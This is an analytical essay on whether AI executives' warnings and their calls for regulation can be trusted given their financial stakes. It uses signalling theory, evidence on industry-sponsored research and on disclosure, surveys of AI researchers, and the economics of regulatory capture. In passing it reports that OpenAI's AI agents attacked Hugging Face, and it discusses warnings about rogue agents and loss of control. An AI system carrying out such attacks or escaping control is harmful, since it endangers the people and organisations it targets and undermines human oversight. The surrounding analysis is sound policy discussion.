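Wolitzky (2024) gives the example of a bias of 0.1 in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT. Two messages are possible but three are not, because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4 is below the limit of 1, while 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.1 = 1.2 is above it. The sender reports a low danger if it is below 0.3 and a high one if it is above. The government chooses 0.15 after a low report and 0.65 after a high one. A sender who sees a danger of exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both choices, so he gains nothing by lying. Without any message, the government would choose 0.5 and lose 0.083 on average. With the two messages, it loses about 0.031.

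The low message is more informative because it narrows the possible level of danger to less than a third of the scale. So an interested party tells the audience more when speaking against their own interest, as when someone who gains from alarm offers reassurance or someone who gains from calm gives a warning.

At a bias of 0.25, the lower band shrinks to nothing, so the sender always reports a high danger and the government should ignore him. Two distinct messages would be possible only if 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.25 were less than 1, but it equals 1.

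Nobody can measure b for an AI executive, or even be sure whether it is positive or negative. Still, the model supports a rough rule that an interested speaker's broad message is more credible than his exact figures. Amodei's warning that rogue AI agents are a serious near-term danger may carry information even if his estimate of six to twelve months carries very little.

A biased speaker can do better than this in several ways. One is to have a longer conversation. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) showed that repeated exchanges improve on a single message for biases between 0.125 and about 0.354, a range that includes 0.25. Another is to make comparisons. Wolitzky describes a seller who has two goods and wants the buyer to take one, but doesn't care which. The buyer can't trust his praise, but she can trust him about which is better, because he has no reason to lie about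 the order. Similarly, a company that gains from alarm in general could be believed about which of two dangers is worse, provided it profits equally from both.

Speaking in public can also make an interested party more credible. If a speaker wants to exaggerate to one audience and understate to another, the two temptations may cancel out when both are listening. An executive who publishes an essay that both customers and lawmakers will read is in roughly this position. The cynics' objection that companies speak to each audience separately is therefore stronger for private lobbying than for public essays.

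A cheap-talk game always has an outcome in which the audience ignores everything the speaker says, so the speaker has no reason to say anything useful. Complete cynicism about AI companies could be self-fulfilling in the same way.

### When rivals agree

Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, added a second expert, who knows the same facts and speaks after hearing the first. If both experts want to push the decision in the same direction, hearing both reveals no more than hearing the less biased one alone. If they want to push it in opposite directions, hearing both helps, unless both are so extreme that neither reveals anything. Even when it helps, the experts hold something back after one round, but Krishna and Morgan add in the published version (2001) that a longer debate with rebuttals may bring out everything they know.

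Anthropic and OpenAI both earn most of their money from closed models, so their agreement on a question that sets closed models against open ones should add little to what either would say alone. Agreement between one of them and a company that profits from open-weight models is stronger evidence. The signers of the July defence of open-weight models, which Willison quotes, argued that closed models can be breached, misused or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. That argument suits Nvidia. But OpenAI had itself disclosed, as Fortune reported, that its models were behind the July attack on Hugging Face. Both sides therefore accept that closed models can be dangerous, though they disagree about whether open ones are safer.

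### Measured effects of a stake

The theory doesn't show how far money sways real experts. Medicine has the best data, because drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, pooled results from papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It included 75 papers, though each calculation used only some of them.

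Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers found only four usable papers on harms, too few for a firm conclusion.

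The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the usual checks miss whatever causes the difference. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists stages at which they think a sponsor can influence a study, including the framing of the question, the analysis and the choice of which results to publish. Conclusions also matched results less often in sponsored studies, so a careful reader could catch some of the spin. Part of the difference may be innocent, since companies presumably prefer to pay for trials of products they expect to work.

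These figures suggest a moderate discount. A reader who threw out every sponsored trial would lose a lot of sound evidence. A conflict of interest may well distort an executive's essay more than a drug trial, because the essay has no protocol, control group or regulator, but nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

Telling people about a conflict of interest does not reliably protect them from its effects. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) with 147 Carnegie Mellon students, who acted as either estimators or advisers. The estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The advisers examined each jar closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and sent the estimators a written suggestion.

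Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate. Others earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and for half of this second group, roughly, a note below the suggestion revealed how they earned their pay. The advisers also made private estimates, with a bonus for accuracy. The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, contains these averages:

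| | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advice by another $4. The estimators trusted it less, but the gap between the advice and their guesses grew by only about $2.50, which was not statistically significant. Their errors grew by about 30%. The average guess in the disclosed group was almost exactly right, but individual guesses varied widely.

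The hidden conflict did not make the students' estimates less accurate, because they undervalued the jars when there was no conflict, and inflated advice happened to bring them closer to the truth. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and four real houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. On average, advisers who shared the estimators' interest suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to disclose their conflict suggested $255,394. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

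The researchers offer two explanations. An adviser who expects a discount may exaggerate to make up for it, and one who has disclosed a conflict of interest may feel entitled to give biased advice. Follow-up experiments strongly supported the second explanation but gave mixed support to the first, because some advisers became more restrained after disclosure.

Anthropic's prospectus disclosed the exact number of shares the founders held. If these results carry over, readers who know about the shares may still discount too little, and the founders may feel freer to argue for what suits them. However, students guessing at coins are in a very different situation from executives writing about extinction, and the evidence from real disclosure laws is mixed. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, while a federal law had little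 effect on drug companies' average payments to doctors and led to larger payments to fewer doctors.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives the advice. In a dice game that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, 52% of players followed bad advice from an adviser with a hidden interest, and 81% did so when the adviser disclosed it, because refusing then felt like an accusation. Someone reading an essay alone is mostly free of that pressure, but a senator questioning an executive in person may not be.

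A second opinion helped more. People who received advice from one adviser with a conflict and one without gave less weight to the conflicted adviser. But this worked only when both opinions arrived together and were honestly labeled, and the bias was obvious.

### The arm's-length tests

An arm's-length test checks whether a speaker would have said the same thing without a stake in the matter. The name comes from tax law. A company that sells goods to its own foreign subsidiary can set the price so that the profit appears wherever taxes are lowest. Under the arm's-length principle, which is part of the OECD's model tax treaty, the price should be what unrelated companies would have agreed in similar circumstances. A tax inspector can look for comparable sales between unrelated companies and doesn't need to prove bad intent. No writer on AI pledges appears to have applied the term to the pledges,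 though Alexander's defence of the signers relies on two of the four tests below.

The closest thing to a disinterested judgment is the opinion of people who understand AI and own no shares in AI companies. If they give the same warning as the executives, a reader can rely on them and disregard what the executives say. This works best for warnings. It is less useful for requests, because an academic may share the fear but reject the remedy, and it doesn't help with commitments, because only the company can keep them.

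A cynical executive can pass the test by repeating a true warning. The test can also mislead about the danger itself, because academics may have taken their views from the companies' own research or may hope for a grant or a job. People who already fear AI are also more likely to study its risks. Where independent experts are scarce, the next best source is a rival with the opposite stake.

If someone gave the same warning before he had anything to gain from it, money did not create the belief. The equivalent in the coin experiment would be asking the advisers for an estimate before telling them how they would be paid. The conflicted advisers' private estimates were slightly higher than the others', which hints that they had partly persuaded themselves, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Estimates from before the game would have shown whether their beliefs had shifted.

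Statements a speaker made before he first hoped to profit from AI, which may be well before he received any shares, are useful for judging his later warnings. They are also useful for judging his requests if the old proposal was specific enough to compare with the new one, since a vague statement can match almost any later one. They can't show whether a company will keep a promise. By this standard, Amodei's remarks from 2013 are better evidence than what Altman wrote in 2015, shortly before he started OpenAI. But a sincere believer may found a company because of his belief, then find it very hard to change his mind once his fortune depends on it, and his early and later statements would match even though he was deceiving himself.

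A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for someone insincere. Dean explains that such signals stay reliable because they cost some kinds of sender more than others. Suppose that delaying a model costs a company $500 million in sales and earns it $200 million in goodwill (both figures are invented). A company that cares only about profit will not delay, but one that values the extra safety at more than $300 million will, so a delay helps the public tell the two apart. If the goodwill were worth $600 million, both companies would delay and the public could not distinguish them this way.

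The best time to apply this test to a commitment is when keeping it starts to hurt the company. Signing a pledge takes too little sacrifice to pass. When a company asks for a new rule, the test is how much the rule would hurt it compared with its rivals. But a company can fake a sacrifice, for instance by announcing a delay to a model that was not ready anyway. Even a real sacrifice proves only that the company believes what it says, and people have made great sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

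**Outside verification.** *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk, in which people can lie freely, to verifiable information, which people can withhold but cannot lie about. An outside inspector moves a company towards the verifiable end. Inspection suits commitments and the factual parts of a warning, such as a claim that a certain model can break into computers. It does little for a request for a new law, because an inspector can confirm the facts behind the proposal but not whether the law is wise.

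The inspector must be free to choose what to examine and to publish what she finds. Loewenstein and colleagues recall that before the American mortgage crisis, the firms that issued mortgage bonds could hire and fire the agencies that rated them. An insincere company can also withhold awkward evidence, word its promise so loosely that nothing would break it, or rewrite the promise before it falls due. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, concluded that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). An inspector who compared the companies' conduct only with the newest wording could miss that the commitments had been weakened.

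Self-deception is harder to catch than lying, because a company that believes its models are safe will let inspectors in and give them its own list of things to check. The sponsored trials that Lundh and colleagues reviewed also did well on the standard checks.

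## Whether people without a stake give the same warning

A reader can check the executives' warnings without judging anyone's sincerity. They can look at whether experts who own no part of an AI company share the fear, and whether the executives voiced it before they founded their companies.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The researchers answered the survey in December 2024, about a year and a half before Anthropic and OpenAI filed to list their shares.

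The survey goes to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the team wrote to about 20,000 authors from five conferences and a journal in 2023, everyone whose contact details it could find. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The team paid people to take part, and 15% did that year. In 2024 only about a tenth replied, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

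The main question about risk is how likely advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, some randomly chosen respondents got a version limited to the next hundred years, and others got one about humans failing to control AI systems. SMARTmania reports that 1,489 people answered in 2024, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. More than half gave at least 10%, and 72% wanted safety research given higher priority, as Alexander notes on Astral Codex Ten.

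| Survey | Respondents | Median chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% or 10%, depending on wording | – |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% or 10%, depending on wording | 38% to 51%, depending on wording |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | More than half |

The 2023 shares come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The 2016 figure, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), is for a slightly different question about "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Researchers were therefore giving the danger a real chance six years before ChatGPT, when most of the money had yet to arrive. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that another team got a lower median, 2%, from a similar question.

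Alexander says that most of the 1,580 are academics with no company affiliation. Testing whether money drives the worry would require comparing their answers with those of industry researchers, but neither Alexander, SMARTmania nor AI Impacts' summary reports the two groups separately. For 2023, AI Impacts says that every group it checked had a median of at least 5%. Those groups seem to have included both industry and academia, but their medians could still differ widely.

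A University College London survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in academia and industry what worried them most about AI. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) reports that about 3% named existential risk, with the same share in both groups. The groups did differ over whether companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, a question on which industry's profits directly depend. Tech Brew (2025), apparently describing the same survey, reported that 25% of industry researchers were in favour, against 20% of the British public. Academics sided with the public. The gap of about five points is small, but it is the kind a financial stake would produce, and the two groups showed no such gap on existential risk.

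Karanam reads the 3% as a corrective to the headlines about extinction, but it doesn't contradict the other survey. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Another 4% said their main worry was controlling AI or aligning it with human values.

### Objections to the survey

Nine out of ten people whom AI Impacts contacted in 2024 didn't answer. If all of them thought the risk was negligible, the share of researchers who put it at 10% or more would fall from about half to about 5%. Alexander himself raised this problem in an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, where he suggested that the least speculative people might find the subject stupid and throw the survey away.

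AI Impacts has good evidence that worried people did not skew its survey. In 2023 it looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people were unlikely to have answered out of alarm, yet their median was 5%, the same as everyone else's. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest.

This doesn't settle whether people who dismiss the risk chose not to respond. AI Impacts guesses, from a tiny informal poll, that about a tenth of non-respondents refused because of their opinions. If they would all have given the risk less than 10%, and the other non-respondents resembled those who answered, the share giving at least 10% would drop only from 50% to about 46%. The guess would have to be far too low for the share to fall much further.

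The wording of the question is a more serious problem. In a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, one group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then gave odds in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts responds that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that people who mean a tiny chance would naturally enter 0% or 1%, which doesn't explain a median of 5%. It concedes that the question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, and that many respondents may have been thinking of disempowerment.

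Readers should therefore not rely on the exact figure. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that these experts in AI research may be poor forecasters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety. But for judging the executives, it is enough that many people who don't own AI companies take the danger seriously.

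Academics have interests too, including their reputations. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, an academic's account of an October 2026 safety event, explains that researchers learned to avoid predictions after the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad name for promising too much. According to the author, academics are still somewhat more cautious than others about speculating. This caution should make their answers less alarming, so it can't explain their worry.

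In the most recent survey, more AI researchers shared the executives' worry than supported their request to slow development. The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in early October 2026, after the summer's hacks and Amodei's first essay. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 40% wanted the most advanced development slowed. The sample is small.

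### Insiders, and people who left

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI, have campaigned about the danger of AI since 2023. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 50%, and in September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade "doesn't seem unreasonable", as NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports.

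Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but he also says in the same post that Hinton quit a job at Google in 2023. He doesn't say whether Hinton kept any Google shares. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, is a clearer example of someone without a stake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the one-sentence statement on extinction of May 2023 also deserves weight because many of the experts who signed it are independent of industry.

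People who quit have usually given something up, though the sums are poorly documented. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in equity when he refused OpenAI's non-disparagement clause, though he may have lost less. The amount he risked is still the right figure for judging his sincerity, because he had to decide before he knew the outcome.

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, ten weeks before its shares began trading. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, of "gambling with our lives". Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. According to a column by Erick Erickson on the conservative site Townhall, Coxon had been at Anthropic for at most four months, so he had probably received little stock and mostly gave up a claim on future shares. Alexander's estimate is still plausible, because unvested stock at Anthropic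 averaged about $17 million per employee at the listing price.

Coxon also disputed the charge of hype. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces posts in which he wrote that the fear "is not a marketing stunt" and that many executives and senior researchers speak more mildly to the press than in private. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that he told readers both companies play down the power of what they are building. If he is right, the executives' public warnings understate what they believe. Outsiders can't check what he heard in private, but he no longer had a job at either company to protect.

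Others followed him. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said Coxon was right, and that Jonathan Richard Schwarz said he had left the same company after seven years and turned down offers from other AI firms. Some current employees also agreed with Coxon and gave numbers, several of which are listed in Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Together with figures from Alexander and SMARTmania, these numbers allow a rough comparison between people who still work at an AI company and people who don't.

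| Person | Position | Estimated chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Works at Anthropic | More than 10% within a decade |
| Neel Nanda | Works at Google DeepMind | At least 10% |
| Marcus Williams | Works at OpenAI | 70% within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving | Left OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI | About 80% |
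| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google | 10% to 50% |

The people who left are at least as worried as most of those who stayed. If owning shares inflated the estimates, the leavers' estimates should be lower. However, alarmed people are more likely to leave, and more likely to talk about it. Nanda's and Irving's figures come from interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which says that it found people through its own contacts and that safety team members are over-represented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told the interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

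A letter of June 2024, often called the "right to warn" letter, is harder to explain as a business strategy. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. They said that AI could deepen inequality, spread misinformation and become autonomous enough to cause many deaths, and that the companies had "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight. Verma and Tiku, in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers*, list its four demands:

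- no agreements that forbid staff to criticise a company over risks
- an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns
- a culture that allows open criticism
- no retaliation against staff who reveal confidential information after other channels have failed

The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and that no law yet covered the risks that worried them. Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

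The demands would have reduced the companies' control over some of what their employees reveal, and none would have kept out a competitor or raised a share price. The letter is therefore better evidence of what employees think than *Pacing the Frontier*, which OpenAI helped to word, though thirteen people are a tiny sample. OpenAI's spokesperson replied to the letter only that the company agreed "rigorous debate is crucial".

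### What the executives said before they had companies

Alexander has collected early statements by three of the men who now run frontier AI companies.

Amodei has the longest record, beginning with a 62-page debate about strategy, dated 27 October 2013, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. On 21 July 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which developers would neglect safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO.

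Altman warned about AI and asked for regulation in February 2015. That June, according to Astral Codex Ten, he said that AI would probably end the world but that people would build some great companies first. Some took this as a joke, but it at least suggests that he had the business opportunity in mind six months before he started OpenAI. This is another reason to give his record less weight than Amodei's.

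Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, the year before he co-founded OpenAI, and said he was inclined to support national or international oversight. He later backed his warning by agreeing to give $10 million, a small sum for him, to AI safety research.

The same history reflects less well on Greg Brockman, who signed OpenAI's November 2026 memo with Altman. Hedley told the *New Yorker*, which Alexander quotes, that when he presented his plan for a coalition in 2017, Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" This is one colleague's memory of some meetings, and Brockman may have changed his mind since. But nothing in Hedley's account suggests that Brockman wanted shared limits before he had a fortune at stake.

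Given the dates, the other three can't have invented the danger to sell shares in 2026, but money may since have kept them believing in it.

One check is to find somebody who started with the same belief as Amodei but didn't found an AI company. Paul Christiano worked with Amodei on OpenAI's small safety team in 2017, and they had already written a paper on AI safety together. He left in 2021 to start a non-profit, the same year Amodei founded Anthropic. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He and Amodei still give similar warnings, although their fortunes have diverged enormously. This is only one pair, and they may still influence each other, but it suggests that Amodei would hold his view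 without the shares.

The early record suggests that Amodei's remedy has changed. He already wanted AI developers to cooperate in 2017, but his call for a slowdown is new. In September 2026, according to Infobae, he wrote that the pause some people called for in 2023 "made little sense" at the time, because studying alignment in that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk.

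He attributes the change to two developments: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's competitive position also changed. In 2023 it was releasing its first Claude model, and a pause would have left it behind OpenAI. By 2026 it was one of the leaders, which lose less from a slowdown that binds everyone. Either those developments or Anthropic's new position could explain why he changed his mind when he did, and we can't tell which from his early statements.

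Infobae also finds the same diagnosis in Amodei's September essay and Coxon's resignation. Coxon concluded that he should leave, while Amodei concluded that Anthropic should admit outside evaluators and keep training models until others agree to slow down. According to SMARTmania, Irving, who has also left, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another and could simply stop. People who gave up their stake share Amodei's fear, but some reject the part of his plan that lets Anthropic keep training models.

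### Donors who also own shares

Critics say that many of the supposedly independent voices take money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Erickson's column for Townhall makes this charge in the most detail. He says he asked Anthropic's model Claude to gather the evidence and that it wrote nearly all of the text.

Some of the column's claims are about money and can be checked. It reports that Coxon received a scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. It also reports that the first three accounts to spread Coxon's post belong to people whose organisations receive grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs donations by Jaan Tallinn, another early investor. It adds that Moskovitz has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy. The column gets at least one detail wrong, saying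 that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first big funding round, which Tallinn led.

The rest of the column's case is insinuation and doesn't show that an investor arranged anything. The column notes that the *Wall Street Journal* published its story 18 minutes before Coxon posted, but people who want attention often give a newspaper the story in advance. It also notes that 76% of a sample of accounts that shared his post were foreign, but a post with 165 million views will reach a lot of foreigners.

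Even the grants are weak evidence of a plot to help Anthropic. Coxon took the scholarship four years before he resigned. When he resigned, he accused Anthropic of recklessness shortly before its listing, which would tend to hurt a shareholder like Tallinn. Tallinn was also worried about existential risk before he invested. He co-founded a centre to study it at Cambridge in 2012, nine years before Anthropic existed. It is more likely that donors like him support people who already share their fears.

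Selection of this kind still matters, because donors can decide which worried people get an office and a press team. If the same few donors pay for many of the organisations that warn about AI, those organisations should count as fewer independent voices than they appear to be. Johnston's reply that the critics have financial backers too is fair, but it doesn't make the advocates any more independent.

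AI Impacts has faced a similar suspicion that it shaped its survey to please its funders. Grace replies that funding for such work has been easy to find, and that the team spent much of the survey money on paying respondents, to attract people who weren't already worried. Readers have to take her word about the funding, but they can inspect the questions. Even if donors paid for the survey, it is hard to see how they could have bought the opinions of hundreds of researchers who had hardly thought about the subject.

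### The sceptics' stakes

People who play down the danger often have money in AI as well. LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, says he isn't worried, but Alexander points out that he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. He is the only one of the three winners who has a company to protect and the only one who offers reassurance. Three people are too few to prove anything, and LeCun's arguments may be right whatever he owns, but his reassurance deserves as much skepticism as Amodei's alarm.

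Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has publicly dismissed fears of AI doom. Nvidia sells the chips that other companies use to train their models, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales. His interest is simpler than Amodei's. Amodei might gain from a rule that hampered his rivals more than Anthropic, while Nvidia supplies most of the industry and would lose if the industry as a whole bought fewer chips.

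Venture investors such as Sacks and Gurley make their money from young companies that grow fast, and strict rules would make that harder. But they don't all agree. Infobae reports that Jason Calacanis, another investor, asked whether Anthropic was following a playbook for regulatory capture or whether its staff saw something others did not, and he left the question open.

The timing of their statements supports the sceptics' credibility less than it supports Amodei's. LeCun worked for Meta for years before he started his company, and Nvidia was selling chips for AI long before anyone asked Huang about extinction, so any reassurance they gave in those years came when they already had a stake.

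Some people without an obvious stake agree with the sceptics that extinction is the wrong thing to worry about, including several of the academic critics who called the 2023 statement hype. Survey results are also partly reassuring. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of the researchers who answered thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

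## Whether the rules the companies ask for would favour them

Outside experts can share the executives' fears about AI without supporting the rules the executives ask for. Lawmakers can judge those rules from the text of a proposal by working out who would pay for them, who would be exempt and which existing laws they would replace.

### How a company can profit from regulation

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually obtains the regulation that governs it and shapes it for its own benefit. Governments can keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products, fix prices or pay subsidies, and companies offer politicians votes and money in return. For example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new major airline in 40 years, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory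 Capture* (2026). Companies tend to win because a few of them each stand to gain a lot, while millions of customers each lose too little to fight back.

A company can even profit from a rule that makes its own work more expensive, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). It gains if the rule pushes up the market price by more than it pushes up the company's own costs. Suppose that a market leader sells 100 million units a year, and that a new rule adds $1 to its cost per unit but $3 to its rivals'. If the market price then goes up by $2, the leader makes an extra $1 on each unit, or $100 million a year if its sales hold steady. If the price goes up by only 50 cents, the leader loses $50 million. (These figures are invented.)

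This theory fits AI imperfectly because American companies also compete with Chinese open-weight models, which Hot Air says are up to 30 times cheaper. If customers can switch to models that an American law doesn't cover, American companies can't raise their prices much and will have to absorb the cost. Hot Air suspects that the real aim is to force Chinese models out of the market, but none of Amodei's five principles would do that. He does support three bills to tighten chip controls, as thezvi notes, and these would slow Chinese developers.

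The economist Bruce Yandle described a common kind of coalition in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday sales of alcohol on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies the idea to Amodei and concludes that "the preacher and the bootlegger are one and the same".

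We can't judge from the bootleggers' profits whether closing the shops on Sundays was a good idea. But the Baptists would presumably also have welcomed a crackdown on illegal sellers, which the bootleggers would have fought. So when a company asks for regulation, it is worth finding out which versions it resists.

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. By that definition, a good law is not capture, even if a company lobbied for it and profits from it.

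### Who pays a fixed cost

E.J. Antoni and Peter St. Onge, economists at the conservative Heritage Foundation, argue on Townhall that audits, licences and mandatory evaluations create fixed costs that large companies can absorb but "three guys in a garage" cannot. The table shows how heavy a hypothetical compliance cost of $10 million a year would be for AI developers of different sizes, first if the law covers all of them and then if it exempts those with revenue below $500 million.

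| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0 |
| $400 million | 2.5% | 0 |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The exemption frees small startups completely. Relative to revenue, the burden is heaviest for mid-sized companies just above the threshold. If compliance costs the same for both, a company with $600 million in revenue pays about 83 times as large a share of its revenue as a company with $50 billion.

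Companies just below the revenue threshold have a reason to stay there. If a developer with revenue of $499 million makes 10 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it needs another $100 million in sales to earn back the $10 million that crossing the threshold would cost. It might limit its growth instead, or try to split itself in two.

The law can also hurt small companies that it doesn't cover. Many start-ups adapt open-weight models released by larger developers, and if the law leads those developers to stop releasing models, the start-ups lose the models they build on.

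### Where the thresholds lie

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic had helped to pass both laws and Illinois's SB 315, and he described all three as transparency laws. Such rules require little extra work from Anthropic, since it already published much of what they require, but thresholds like these also make them a poor way to shut out start-ups.

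Along with the June essay, Anthropic published a framework for a federal law. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the law would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would include well-funded developers that don't yet earn much from AI. Covered developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire at least one independent evaluator. Anthropic also wants the government to review the thresholds every year and eventually replace the compute threshold with a measure of what models can do.

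Hot Air published the objection that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also in the draft bill Anthropic showed to members of Congress, is far below the frontier. Today's leading models take about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, a hundred times as much, and even California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. On its own, the 10²⁵ threshold would cover many models that are clearly not at the frontier. But if the bill kept the June framework's financial tests, it would still exempt small companies, and the lower threshold would affect only wealthy developers with fairly modest models.

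A self-interested company may instead want a high threshold. Some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described companies trying to raise the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer of their own models would count as advanced.

### From the June framework to the November principles

Anthropic's requests changed a good deal over six months, mostly towards stricter rules. The draft bill, which leaked in October, was in some ways less strict.

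| | June framework and essay | Draft bill leaked in October | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to block a model | Government may block release if outside testing reveals unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Commerce Department must persuade a federal court that the danger is imminent and very large | Agency may block training, internal use or release if safeguards don't match the model's capabilities |
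| Limit on speed | None | None | Wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next |
| State laws | States keep an important role | Federal law overrides some state rules on frontier safety | States may go further in most areas |

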